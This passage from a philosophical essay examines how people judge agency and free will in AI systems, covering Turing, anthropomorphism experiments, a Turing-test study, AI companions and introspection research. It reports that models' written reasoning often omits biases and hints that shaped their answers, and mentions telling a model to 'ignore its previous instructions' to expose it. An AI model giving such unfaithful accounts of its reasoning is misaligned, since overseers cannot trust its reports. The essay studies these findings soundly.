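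A third study is better evidence that people apply different standards to humans and machines. Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. Participants consistently saw the human as more of a cause than the AI, even when both performed the same action in different stories. The ratings fit two explanations. People may think a cause must have something that only humans have, which would be a difference in conditions. Or they may require only that the actor controlled the action, but assume this of a human and want evidence of it from a machine, which would be a difference in threshold.

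Carro and Lagnado also added the developer to the story. Participants gave the developer a large causal role, even though the developer was furthest from the theft, and they reduced the user's share but not the AI's. In the stories by Mele and Pereboom, by contrast, learning about a designer makes many people less willing to hold the man responsible. The two findings don't conflict, because causing something is a weaker notion than being responsible for it, but they show that people don't necessarily regard an AI system as a mere instrument when they're told about the company that built it.

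In the last variation, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model and an agentic component that acts. Participants judged the agentic component to be more of a cause than the language model. In the booking agent, a few lines of ordinary code send the cancel command to the calendar, and everything that resembles weighing options happens in the language model. A judge who hears about the parts separately may therefore attribute the action to the simpler part because it carries out the action, or because it is called "agentic".

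## When changing the standard is justified

People's standards for judging machines can shift for bad reasons, such as how many other machines they have seen recently. But if a machine passes a test in a way that shows the test was poor, the judge should drop that test.

### Signs and constitutive conditions

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. One of his sample questions describes a chess position and asks for the next move. That was a sensible question in 1950, when everyone who played chess well was a person and could do many other things.

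Deep Blue showed that a system can be skilled at chess without having general intelligence. As Buckner (2021) notes in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, its programmers would have had to reprogram it completely before it could play any other game. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) lists flexible intelligence among the features that would make an AI system count as a digital mind, but skill in a narrow domain such as chess is less relevant.

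Chess skill was a sign of intelligence, meaning something that usually accompanies it. A sign differs from a constitutive condition, which is part of what it is to have a property. For example, fever is a sign of flu, but infection with the virus is what makes an illness flu. Someone who stops treating chess skill as a sign of intelligence has learned something about chess, and may not have changed her view of what intelligence is.

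The same sign can be stronger evidence in one group than in another. Suppose half of the people who have some property also have a certain skill, while only 1% of those who lack the property do. Finding the skill in a person then multiplies the odds that she has the property by 0.5/0.01, or 50. Now suppose engineers build so many machines with the skill alone that it is equally common in machines with and without the property. Finding the skill in a machine then leaves the odds unchanged, while in people it still multiplies them by 50. It is therefore not a double standard to count chess skill as evidence of intelligence in a child but not in a program. A constitutive condition, however, must apply to both. If agency consists partly in having goals, then the child and the program both need goals to be agents.

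This defence is easy to abuse, because a critic can say that anything a machine achieves was only ever a sign. It is convincing for chess because Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess. A critic who stops treating planning as a sign of agency should likewise be able to describe a system that plans but clearly fails her remaining conditions for agency.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, defend revision on a larger scale. They think researchers have to start from human capacities, but only as a guide to what to look for. As researchers learn how a model does something, they should revise their concept of the capacity, look again at the mechanism, and repeat. This may produce categories that fit machines better than any taken from human psychology.

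### Double standards

Turing collected claims of the form "you will never be able to make a machine do X", where X might be having initiative, learning from experience, falling in love or doing something really new. He observed that people usually offer no support for these claims, and suspected they were generalising from the machines they had seen, each of which served one narrow purpose. He also noticed that explaining how a machine could do X does little to impress people, because they think a mechanical method must be "rather base". Brooks made much the same complaint half a century later.

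In other replies, Turing asked whether humans meet the same demand. Mathematical logic shows that for any particular digital computer there are questions it cannot answer correctly, but Turing answered that nobody had proved humans free of such limits. To the objection that machines never do anything really new, he asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not grown from what they were taught. Critics who raise these objections still need to give a reason for treating machines and people differently, though Turing's replies don't show that a machine can have initiative or originality.

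Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" to mean defining a mental capacity by the human case while exaggerating how well humans perform. One of his examples is a claim by Bringsjord and colleagues that neural networks cannot do "real" learning, because a real learner can demonstrate what it has learned using formal definitions. A child who has learned to walk fails this test. Buckner distrusts words such as "real" and "genuine" in these debates because a critic can tighten what they require every time a machine succeeds. The same complaint applies to "genuine agency" unless the judge states what it requires and keeps to those requirements.

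Judges can also apply the same condition to people and machines but test them unequally. In one experiment, people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of concluding that a system lacks a capacity because it failed a test, when something unrelated to that capacity caused the failure.

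They describe a second mistake, "mechanistic chauvinism", which is to dismiss a machine's success because its method isn't the one humans use. A model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no human adds that way, but a model that only looks up memorised sums can't, because it would fail on new ones. So a judge may still reject a machine's success if its method does not generalise.

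### Four checks

When a judge adds a condition after seeing a result, she may be protecting a conclusion. One way to check is to find out whether anyone stated the condition before the result was known. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that a machine would equal a brain only when it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. A critic who dismisses a language model's sonnet today because the model felt nothing may be wrong, but her condition is decades older than the model. If she said ten years ago that a good sonnet would be enough, she has changed her own standard. That alone doesn't show that the change was a mistake, because the case for dropping chess as a test also became clear only after a machine had won.

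Ordinary humans, including children and people acting under orders, should also meet any condition for agency that is applied to AI. The two philosophers at Sharif University say that strong free will requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. A four-year-old who hides her brother's toy so that he will look for it has a goal and a plan, but she probably can't revise her ultimate goals in this way. This requirement is therefore too strict for agency. It may still suit the kind of free will that matters for blame, since people also blame small children less.

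Turing described the human "computer" of his day as a person who calculated by following a book of rules, with "no authority to deviate from them in any detail". A judge who says that the booking agent lacks agency because it has to follow instructions would have to say the same of this clerk. If she instead requires that an agent be able to refuse, the clerk qualifies, because he can stop calculating even though he is not allowed to.

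Buckner grants that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines than of people. An office might require its AI booking agent to justify every cancellation in writing but not require this of its staff. But this is a rule about what the agent may do, and breaking it would not show that the agent makes no choices.

A condition should also follow from some reason for caring about agency. Turing's list of things machines supposedly cannot do includes enjoying strawberries and cream. He thought this inability mattered only because it contributes to others, such as the difficulty of a person and a machine being friends in the way two people are. Whether the booking agent can enjoy anything is irrelevant if the office manager cares about agency because she wants to predict what it will do next, but it is an obvious question if she wants to know whether things can go well or badly for it.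 A condition can therefore be reasonable for one purpose and arbitrary for another, so the judge has to say which purpose she has.

The last check is whether the judge would reverse her verdict if the system passed. Turing discusses the objection that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to humans but not to machines. He says that people who argue this way would probably not be interested in any criteria. Someone can hold this view consistently, but she should not present it as a test that machines happen to fail. Millière and Rathkopf similarly point out that if a capacity requires a biological brain by definition, no experiment on a computer can bear on whether the computer has it.

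### Loosening the standard

*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) discusses both premature dismissal and premature acceptance of machine minds. Changing the standard can lead people to the second as well as the first, as in Turing's reply to Ada Lovelace. Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a planned mechanical computer, had no pretensions to "originate anything". Turing suggested that a better version of the objection would be that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replied that machines surprised him very often. He admitted that this was largely because he rushed his calculations of what they would do.

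The new condition is much easier to meet. A machine of 1950 met it whenever Turing was careless, and a faulty printer meets it too. People ask whether a machine originates things to find out whether the credit belongs to the machine or to its programmer, and the new condition has little to do with that. Turing expected a critic to say that the surprise reflected no credit on the machine, and the critic seems to be right about this.

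Excusing failures can have the same effect. Webb and colleagues found that language models match or surpass average human performance on puzzles such as working out how one string of letters was changed and changing another string in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting, which the models do poorly without a tool for running code, so the failure doesn't show that they lack analogical reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible. Such an excuse is fair if someone can test it, for example by giving the model the tool and seeing whether it succeeds. If the defender will make another excuse whatever happens, he is no more open to evidence than the critic who appeals to the immortal soul.

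*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) says that existing systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" when compared fairly and without anthropocentric bias, in a passage quoted by Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Some loosening is certainly fair, since almost every human would fail a standard that required matching Einstein, as *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) remarks. But a judge who removes a condition should have a reason that doesn't depend on which systems then pass. List's account of alternative possibilities does well on this point, since he worked it out for humans in 2012, long before there were agents like Voyager to apply it to.

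### When the concept itself is unsettled

The checks assume that there is a fact about what free will requires, which a judge can get right or wrong. Revisionists about free will and responsibility doubt that ordinary usage settles what free will requires. In *The Revisionist's Guide to Responsibility*, Vargas (2005) argues that the common-sense idea of moral responsibility conflicts with determinism. He proposes revising the idea, because he thinks most of our practices of holding people responsible would be justified even if determinism were true.

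*A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will* (McCormick, 2022) uses an example from Hilary Putnam to explain how such a change can be more than wordplay. Suppose we discovered that the creatures we call cats are robots controlled by Martians. If "cat" means whatever fits our description of cats, which includes being an animal, then there are no cats. If it means whatever is of the same kind as the familiar examples, then there are cats, and we were wrong about what they are. Mark Heller suggested in 1996 that "free will" may work in the second way, so philosophers should start from clear cases of free action and find out what they have in common.

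Shaun Nichols holds that people use "free will" in two ways, so that a sceptic who says it doesn't exist and a defender who says it does can both be right, and that practical interests may help decide which usage to adopt. Gregg Caruso objects that the defender's usage may also refer to nothing, if something went wrong when people first introduced the term. McCormick thinks we should keep saying that free will exists. Sceptics mostly worry about harming people who don't deserve it, while their opponents worry about what victims of wrongdoing are owed, and she gives priority to the victims.

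If free will means being the ultimate source of one's own character, Strawson would say that nobody has it. If it means whatever the clear human cases share, and that turns out to be responsiveness to reasons, then whether an AI system has it is an empirical question. Choosing between these meanings is partly a decision, so a judge who switches from one to the other has not necessarily discovered anything. But she has to use the same meaning for people and machines. If she applies the looser one to herself and the stricter one to software, she is answering a different question about each.

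Vargas also asks what stops us from using "free will" for whatever capacities best serve our purposes (*Vargas's revisionism*). One difficulty with AI is that people's purposes conflict, for example those of a company that sells agents and a customer who lost money. Anyone who proposes a definition on practical grounds should therefore say whose purposes it serves.

### What "reliable" can still mean

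The philosopher Diane Proudfoot finds a more radical view in Turing's work. In 1948 Turing called intelligence an "emotional" concept, because whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Proudfoot extends this to free will, so that something has free will if and only if it appears to have it to normal judges in normal conditions. She compares free will to colour. A tomato is red because it looks red to normal people in normal light, even though none of its particles is red. Likewise, an action could be free even though earlier events determined it.

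On this view, a judge can still be wrong, as a colour-blind person can be wrong about the tomato's colour. But if normal judges in normal conditions agree, there is no further fact they could have missed. Reliability, in the sense of agreement, would then nearly guarantee validity.

The comparison has a weakness, because a physicist who knows that particles have no colour still sees a red tomato, but an engineer who has traced the booking agent's mechanism may stop seeing an agent. Turing noticed this effect with intelligence, and he wanted a learning machine's teacher to know little about its inner workings. Proudfoot takes this teacher as the model of a normal judge, but it seems odd that learning more about a system should disqualify someone from judging it. What counts as normal can also change. Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without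 expecting to be contradicted. If only usage had changed, Proudfoot's normal judges might give a new verdict about the same machines.

Someone who rejects Proudfoot's view can still call a judgment reliable, but only relative to a stated standard, such as List's conditions with a fixed threshold. People can give better or worse arguments about whether those conditions are the right ones, but they cannot check them against a known case. A realist may insist that free will has a nature that only one standard captures. If the realist is right, two judges could both be reliable by their own standards while one of them is wrong about free will.

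### Keeping a record

A judge who relies on memory may not notice that her standard has changed. She should write down the conditions, the threshold and the result that would change her mind, date the record, and log each amendment with its reason. The record can be as specific as Turing's best-known forecast, which anyone could later check. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

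Suppose one of the two colleagues who disagreed about the cancelled booking had kept such a log:

| Date | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Condition: the agent cancels because it has the goal of getting a room | List's causal control |
| 2 March | Threshold: at least 15 cancellations in 20 runs that ask for a room, and at most 1 in 20 that ask only for a list of free rooms | One log could be a fluke |
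| 2 March | Would change my mind: it cancels about equally often in both | The goal would make no difference |
| 9 March | Result: 18 and 0, so the agent passes | |
| 10 March | Amendment: it must also leave the booking alone if the calendar shows people using the room | A fixed rule, "when asked for a room, delete bookings by people who have left", would also have passed |

The amendment looks suspicious because it came the day after the agent passed, but its reason would apply to any system, a human assistant would meet the new condition, and the condition bears on whether the agent responds to its situation or only follows a fixed rule. The colleague should also state what she will conclude if the agent passes again. Until she has run the new test, she should report the result as "yes" by the 2 March standard and undecided by the 10 March standard. If she amends the standard again the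 day after another pass, anyone reading the log can see the pattern and ask her about it.

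## Reading a system's behaviour and what it says about itself

Once a judge has written down her standard, she needs evidence, and the easiest to get is what the system does and what it says about itself. The office has a log of the booking agent's actions, and anyone can ask the agent why it cancelled the booking. This kind of evidence usually works when people judge each other. It works less well with language models, partly because people are too quick to see things as agents and partly because the models learned from human writing.

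### Shapes, bushes and ELIZA

People who watched Heider and Simmel's film of moving triangles and circles described pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that later experiments extended the finding, and that simple patterns of motion are enough to make things look alive and purposeful. Psychologists call this impression perceived animacy.

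Justin Barrett, who studies the origins of religion, has suggested that humans evolved to detect agents too often because missing a predator can be fatal, while running from a bush in the wind does little harm. If missing a predator is 99 times as harmful as running from a bush, it is better to run whenever the probability of a predator exceeds 1%. Someone who runs when the probability is just above 1% will be wrong about 99 times out of 100. Barrett's account is hard to test directly, but it shows how a sensible habit can produce impressions that are poor evidence of an agent.

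Language can produce the same impression as movement. ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, followed simple rules, many of which turned the user's words into questions. People still credited it with understanding and empathy, a tendency now known as the ELIZA effect. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that modern language models are different, because the impression survives long conversations with them but soon fades with ELIZA. Freire and colleagues answer that models can become less accurate as conversations get longer, and that a more consistent model might simply produce a stronger ELIZA effect. The longer-lasting impression is better evidence of agency only if a long conversation could have revealed a lack of agency.

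People who know they are talking to a machine can still lose sight of that fact. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) draws on diaries, chats and interviews from 24 people who used AI for emotional support at least once a week. The systems' personalised, positive and persuasive language seemed to discourage these users from keeping in mind that they were talking to a machine.

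### What makes people grant a robot free will

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes a 2007 survey in which Gray and colleagues asked people about the mental abilities of 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God. The answers reflected separate judgements of how well each entity could plan and act (agency) and how much it could feel (experience). Experiments with invented robots suggest that experience matters a great deal when people judge free will, although one might expect them to base those judgements on agency.

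The philosopher Joshua Shepherd asked people to imagine robots that behave exactly like humans. One of them, Sal, finds a wallet and either steals or returns it. Participants tended to say Sal acted freely if the story described the robots as conscious, and tended not to if it described them as not conscious.

*When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, by Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, reports two studies with students at Georgia State University on which aspects of consciousness affect people's judgements of free will. In the first, some of the 324 participants read about future robots that can be told apart from humans only by looking inside them. Others read about humans doing the same things. One character cries out when a car door shuts on its hand, and another hesitates between two breakfast cereals. Participants then rated statements from 1 to 7, including eight about free will, such as whether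 the robots' actions are up to them. They attributed much less free will to the robots than to the humans, although both behaved identically. The average ratings for the robots were near the middle of the scale, which suggests that many participants were unsure.

Nahmias and colleagues also told some participants that the robots learn from experience, and told others that programmers had put in everything the robots need to know. This made no discernible difference to any of the ratings. Philosophers who care about where a system's goals come from would expect it to matter. The participants may not share that concern, or a few sentences may not have been enough to stop them from seeing robots as programmed machines.

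In the second study, 278 students read either that the robots really feel pain and emotions or that they only appear to. Participants attributed more free will to the robots described as conscious, though the difference only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.05). The description had no significant effect on how responsible the robots seemed or how well participants thought the robots could reason. Once Nahmias and colleagues took into account how far each participant thought the robots could feel emotions such as fear, guilt and pride, the description made no further difference to answers about free will. Whether participants thought the robots could experience sensations, such as the sounds in music, did not help to predict those answers.

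Nahmias and colleagues propose that people regard a being as free only if its choices can matter to it, which requires feeling. The statistics fit this but don't establish it, because the stories varied consciousness as a whole rather than emotion separately. Participants inclined to see the robots as persons may have rated them higher on both emotion and free will.

Suppose two booking agents cancel the same booking because each has the goal of getting a room. One reports "Room booked", and the other adds that it was so relieved to find something. The second agent meets List's conditions no better than the first, but people who judge as these students did would probably credit it with more free will. A judge who accepts Nahmias and colleagues' view may count relief as relevant, but must then find out whether the agent felt it.

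Astobiza (2023), in *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, put the question more directly to 25 people in Spain. Each participant judged whether a self-driving car acted freely when John, sitting inside, didn't touch the steering wheel, and whether John acted freely when he did touch it. Astobiza reports that participants attributed free will more consistently to humans than to machines (*p* < 0.002) and concludes that the general public does not attribute free will to artificial systems. That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. A percentage based on 25 people has a margin of error of about 20 points, the participants were a convenience sample, and the reported results don't include how many answered "yes" about the car.

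The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, ran a much larger survey on a related question, with a representative sample of 3,500 Americans across 2021 and 2023. In 2023, one in five adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient. If the link that Nahmias and colleagues found holds outside the laboratory, some of these people would probably attribute free will to AI systems too.

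### The Turing test in 2026

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers play Turing's imitation game. Interrogators talked to a person and a machine at the same time, for up to five minutes. The researchers analysed 1,023 of these games. They later recruited 205 more people for games that lasted 15 minutes.

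Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background information about the game. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators took the machine for the human, so guessing would produce 50%.

| Machine | Judged human after up to 5 minutes | Judged human after 15 minutes |
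|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

Interrogators rarely mistook ELIZA for a human, so they were not just guessing. But they did no better than chance against the models with a persona, and worse than chance against GPT-4.5, which they identified correctly in only 27% of those games. Without the persona, they were right about GPT-4.5 in 64% of games. Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right at most 70% of the time therefore came true about 25 years late.

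Participants who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no more accurate. Interrogators did best when they typed something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this. Jones and Bergen leave open whether AI experts, or people with money at stake, could do better. But in short typed conversations, ordinary people can no longer tell whether a witness is a human or a machine from the way it talks.

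This result does not show whether GPT-4.5 has agency. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, but instructions about slang are unlikely to have doubled its agency. The people who competed against that version lost about three games in four, and losing did not make them any less able to choose. Jones and Bergen think the test measures how well a witness fits interrogators' idea of a human, or how poorly it fits their idea of an AI. For example, some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

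The interrogators also asked few questions that could have revealed agency. They made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. The models had an assigned goal, to pass as human, but a model pursuing that goal could have sent the same messages as one that merely continued the conversation in character.

### A companion that looked up a school

Longer acquaintance might give better evidence than 15 minutes of small talk. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) studied AI companions, which people use as friends or romantic partners and which increasingly have the memory and tools of AI agents. They read the code and prompts of 12 open-source projects, including companions, office-style assistants and shared components. They also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions. Nine of the women described their companion as a romantic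 partner.

Several of these systems have a "heartbeat", a timer that starts the model when the user has sent nothing. In a companion called pulse, the model then receives a prompt to choose between exploring, creating, contacting the user and resting. The code sets when the model runs, and the model's output determines what happens next.

One interviewee, P10, was 26 and had no programming experience before she built her companion. She had once mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. After a scheduled wake-up, the companion searched the school's website without being asked, and she was deeply moved. The interviewer asked whether knowing that a program had triggered the behaviour would change her feelings. She said it would not, because the programming only woke the companion up, and "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment".

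Feng, Xiao and Shen connect P10's answer with Dennett's intentional stance. The women took this stance exactly where the configuration leaves a choice to the model. Whether P10 was right to do so depends on how much she was claiming.

She has good reason to separate the wake-up from the search. She says she scheduled the wake-up but neither requested nor programmed the search, though the researchers did not check her system. If she had programmed the companion to look up that school every evening, the search would have been as much her doing as the wake-up.

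Her claim that the companion decided needs more support. On Dennett's view, she is right to take the intentional stance if ascribing goals to the companion lets her predict its behaviour well. For example, she could predict that it will return more often to things she regrets than to things she mentioned just as often but doesn't care about. A single search is weak evidence for this. Suppose the companion wakes four times a day for five months, or about 600 times, and one wake-up in 200 touches on something personal by accident. She would then have three moving stories even if the companion had no interest in her past, so she would also need to count the wake-ups that produced nothing memorable.

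The memory software could also have helped select the topic. One component in the study, Ombre Brain, scores memories for importance and emotional intensity and lets low-scoring ones fade. With this scoring, a regret would reach the model's prompt more often than a remark about lunch. This doesn't rule out a goal, since people also remember what moved them, but a formula written by someone else would have determined the topic.

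P10 also said that the school "mattered so much to him", which goes beyond the intentional stance. A system whose instructions describe a devoted partner could search for the school whether or not anything matters to it. She seems to have taken the stance reasonably, though on little evidence, and then inferred a feeling that the search could not show.

The women had partly created their own evidence. P9 gave her companion a file for its desires, so one would expect to find a list of desires there. P3 deleted many of her instructions to her companion after it called them too controlling. Developers shape the evidence in similar ways. When the model in pulse selects rest, the software still saves a note about the interval and includes it in later prompts, so the companion can mention a quiet afternoon. An assistant called Sentient uses idle time to merge duplicate records, which does not give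 the impression of a private life.

How strongly an unrequested message suggests initiative depends on the code behind it. In a project called dylan-heartbeat, the model has to produce a specific marker to stay silent, and the program sends almost anything else to the user's phone, so a message may mean only that the model didn't produce the marker. In Miru, another companion, code checks whether the user has been active recently before delivering a message. The user cannot tell from the conversation which arrangement is in use.

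These women had set up the mechanisms themselves and still saw choices, which is evidence against Brooks's claim that people see only computation once they understand a system. P1 said she knew that AI has no consciousness, but that her companion felt like a being with a soul. Feng, Xiao and Shen looked for people in lasting relationships with their companions, so the interviews can't show how common this is.

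### Imitation

Descartes thought that using words appropriately in any situation was the only reliable outward sign of thought. It was a good sign while only humans could do it. *Behaviourism's Revenge* uses the term "robustly anthropomimetic" for AI models that consistently mimic complex human verbal and cognitive behaviour, and describes their arrival as largely unanticipated.

A system trained on human text can reproduce the signs by which we recognise a mind, whether or not it has one. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this problem "gaming" in discussing judgements about sentience, and it also affects signs of choice. If a rat stops at a fork in a maze and looks down one path and then the other, we can reasonably suspect that it is comparing them, because it can't have learned the behaviour from descriptions of people hesitating. A language model has been trained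 on many descriptions of people who hesitate, weigh their reasons and regret the result, so it can write "I went back and forth on this" even if it never weighed the options.

These signs, like chess skill in a program, may then be no evidence of choice, but they aren't evidence against it either. A model might become good at predicting what planners write by learning to plan, much as Levinstein and Herrmann argue that it might acquire beliefs. Someone who says a model only imitates planning still has to show that it doesn't do this by actually planning.

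Some signs are also harder to imitate than others. An actor can copy a weightlifter's groan without being able to lift the weight, and the booking agent could likewise have copied its determined tone. If the agent still gets the room after the office moves to unfamiliar calendar software, a copied tone doesn't explain its success. Copied solutions might explain it if the training text contained similar ones, which is why Voyager's progress from wood to diamond was ambiguous. Behaviour in situations that the training text is unlikely to cover is therefore better evidence than anything the agent says in a familiar situation.

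### "I decided"

Suppose the manager asks the booking agent for an explanation, and it replies, "I decided to cancel the booking because the organiser had left the company." The model receives the log as part of its input, so it can work out this answer by reading the log, as either of the two colleagues could. It can also have learned the form of the answer in training. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that training data include demonstrations of introspection, which give a model "a playbook for *acting* like introspective agents".

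Developers can change such statements without changing how the system picks its actions. After a model has learned to predict text, they train it further to give the kinds of answers they want. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, found that some of the company's older models were reluctant to take part in exercises about their inner states. Variants of the same base models that were trained not to refuse requests did better. A developer could also train a model to say that it is only a program and never decides anything. That denial would be as weak as evidence as the booking agent's "I decided", because the model would say it whether or not it was true.

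A prompt can have the same effect within seconds. In the Turing test experiments, GPT-4.5 presented itself as a young human because the researchers told it to. Anyone using a system's statements about itself as evidence should first read its instructions.

Lindsey sets four criteria for a report that shows real awareness of an inner state:

1. The report is accurate.
2. It depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
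3. The influence is internal, which means that the model did not infer the state by reading its own output.
4. The model represents to itself that it is in this state, and doesn't just put the state into words.

A model that outputs "I am a language model" meets the first criterion but perhaps not the second, since it may output that sentence only because its training included it. The booking agent's explanation could also be accurate but fail the third criterion.

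### Experiments on introspection

Lindsey tested whether a model's report depends on an inner state by changing that state. While a model processes text, it produces activations, large sets of numbers that carry information from one layer of the model to the next. Lindsey recorded the activations for a text in capital letters, subtracted those for a control text, and used the difference to represent "all caps". He then told the model that someone might inject a thought, added the difference to its activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

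Lindsey injected concepts into language models and tested whether they could detect them. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought and linked it to loudness or shouting, before the injection had affected its output in a way that could have given the answer away. The best models he tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials when he used the right layer and strength. He calls the ability "highly unreliable" and says failures are still the norm. The models also described how the injected thoughts seemed to them, but he could not verify these details and thinks they may be made up.

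Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing a claim like "I decided". He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. When he repeated the test but also added a representation of bread to the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. The visible text was the same both times, so the answer must have depended partly on the model's earlier internal state. But the model had not written the word in either case, and the intention it claimed the second time was one Lindsey had planted. A statement such as "I meant to do that" can therefore reflect something inside the model and still be wrong.

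*Latent Introspection* (2026) shows how much a model's reports about its inner states can depend on the prompt. When the researchers asked a model whether they had injected a concept into its processing of earlier text, its most likely answer was "no" whether they had or not. When the prompt included an explanation of how a model might have access to its earlier states, the model detected 39.9% of the injections, while the rate of false alarms rose by only 0.6%. If false alarms then occurred in 1% of the trials without an injection, a "yes" would multiply the odds of an injection by about 40, but a "no" would only reduce them to about 60% of what they were. A model's denial that it has some inner state may therefore be weak evidence that it lacks that state.

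Researchers have also tested self-knowledge without changing a model's activations. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), work by Binder and colleagues suggests that a model has information about itself that another model cannot get from the first model's behaviour alone. Research on what models say about their own knowledge of language suggests the opposite, and *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the overall results as mixed.

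Even a perfect score in these experiments would not show that a system is right when it says "I decided". Lindsey can check a report of an injected concept because he injected it, but nobody knows in advance whether "I decided" is true. If the judge requires that a goal causally control the action, she can change the goal and see whether the action and the explanation both change, though she has to intervene on the mechanism to do this. If she requires that the system be the ultimate source of the choice, it's unclear what inner state the report would have to match.

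### Reasoning written before the action

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, this reasoning can affect the answer or action, because it becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next words. If the booking agent writes "The organiser has left, so nobody needs this booking", that sentence can make the command to cancel more likely.

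But the written reasoning may leave out other influences. Turpin and colleagues biased models towards particular answers and asked them to explain their choices. The models generally gave plausible reasons and did not mention the bias. In another experiment, researchers put hints about the answer in the prompt, and the models used the hints but mentioned doing so in only a minority of cases.

The booking agent's sentence about the organiser therefore doesn't show that the organiser's departure led to the cancellation. The agent might have cancelled whichever booking was first in the list. The judge could move the booking further down, or change the record so that the organiser still works there, and see which change affects whether the agent cancels it.

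Omissions like these are stronger evidence that a model's explanation is unreliable than that the model lacks agency. A model that uses a hint without mentioning it has still responded to information that bears on its task. A process can be receptive to reasons, as Fischer and Ravizza require, even if the written account of it is incomplete.

### The same doubt about people

People also misreport the causes of what they do. In experiments that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices, but those reasons demonstrably had not caused the choices.

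In research on choice blindness, participants even explain choices they never made. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which one they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In some trials they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants missed most of the switches and explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had.

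This is much like the experiment with "bread". In both, someone secretly replaces an outcome, and the person or model claims to have intended it. But the people accepted the switch because they didn't notice it, while the model accepted the word only after Lindsey had altered its activations, and otherwise disowned it.

Participants in choice blindness experiments did choose a face, and their unreliable explanations afterwards don't cast doubt on that. A judge who wants to treat people and machines alike should reason the same way about the booking agent. If its explanation turns out to be invented, she can no longer count that explanation as evidence that the agent made a choice, but she shouldn't take the invention as evidence that it didn't.

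The loss matters more for the agent, because a person's explanation is only a small part of the evidence that they make choices. If a human assistant cancelled the booking and gave a false reason, his colleagues would still have years of his other behaviour to go on, and he, like other people, would have made choices long before he could talk about them. Once the judge sets aside the agent's tone and its statements about itself, the remaining evidence is the record of what it does when its situation changes.

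## Measuring goal-directedness with formal tests

People can do more than form an impression of a system's goal-directedness if they record what it does when its situation changes. Goal-directedness means how well a tendency to bring about some outcome explains the system's behaviour. Since 2018, several groups of researchers have proposed ways to calculate it, most of which compare how well rival explanations predict what the system does.

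### A machine in a corridor

Suppose a machine in a corridor moves left ten times, towards its charger. It may be seeking the charger, or it may always go left. If we allow for an occasional slip, each move has a probability of 0.9 under either hypothesis, so the whole sequence has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, under both. The ten moves therefore favour neither hypothesis, and another hundred moves to the left wouldn't help us tell them apart.

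Someone then carries the charger to the right-hand end, and the machine moves right three times. Each of these moves has a probability of 0.9 under the hypothesis "it seeks the charger" and 0.1 under "it always goes left". The evidence now favours charger-seeking by (0.9/0.1)³, or 729 to 1. A judge who initially considered the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 99.9% confident that the machine seeks the charger, provided no other explanation is possible.

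But the charger has a small lamp on it, and the machine may have a reflex towards light. This third hypothesis predicts the same moves as charger-seeking, with the same probabilities, wherever the charger stands. If the judge gave all three equal weight at the start, she should now give charger-seeking and the light reflex about 50% each, and "it always goes left" less than 0.1%. The figure of 729 to 1 was correct, but it compared only charger-seeking with "it always goes left".

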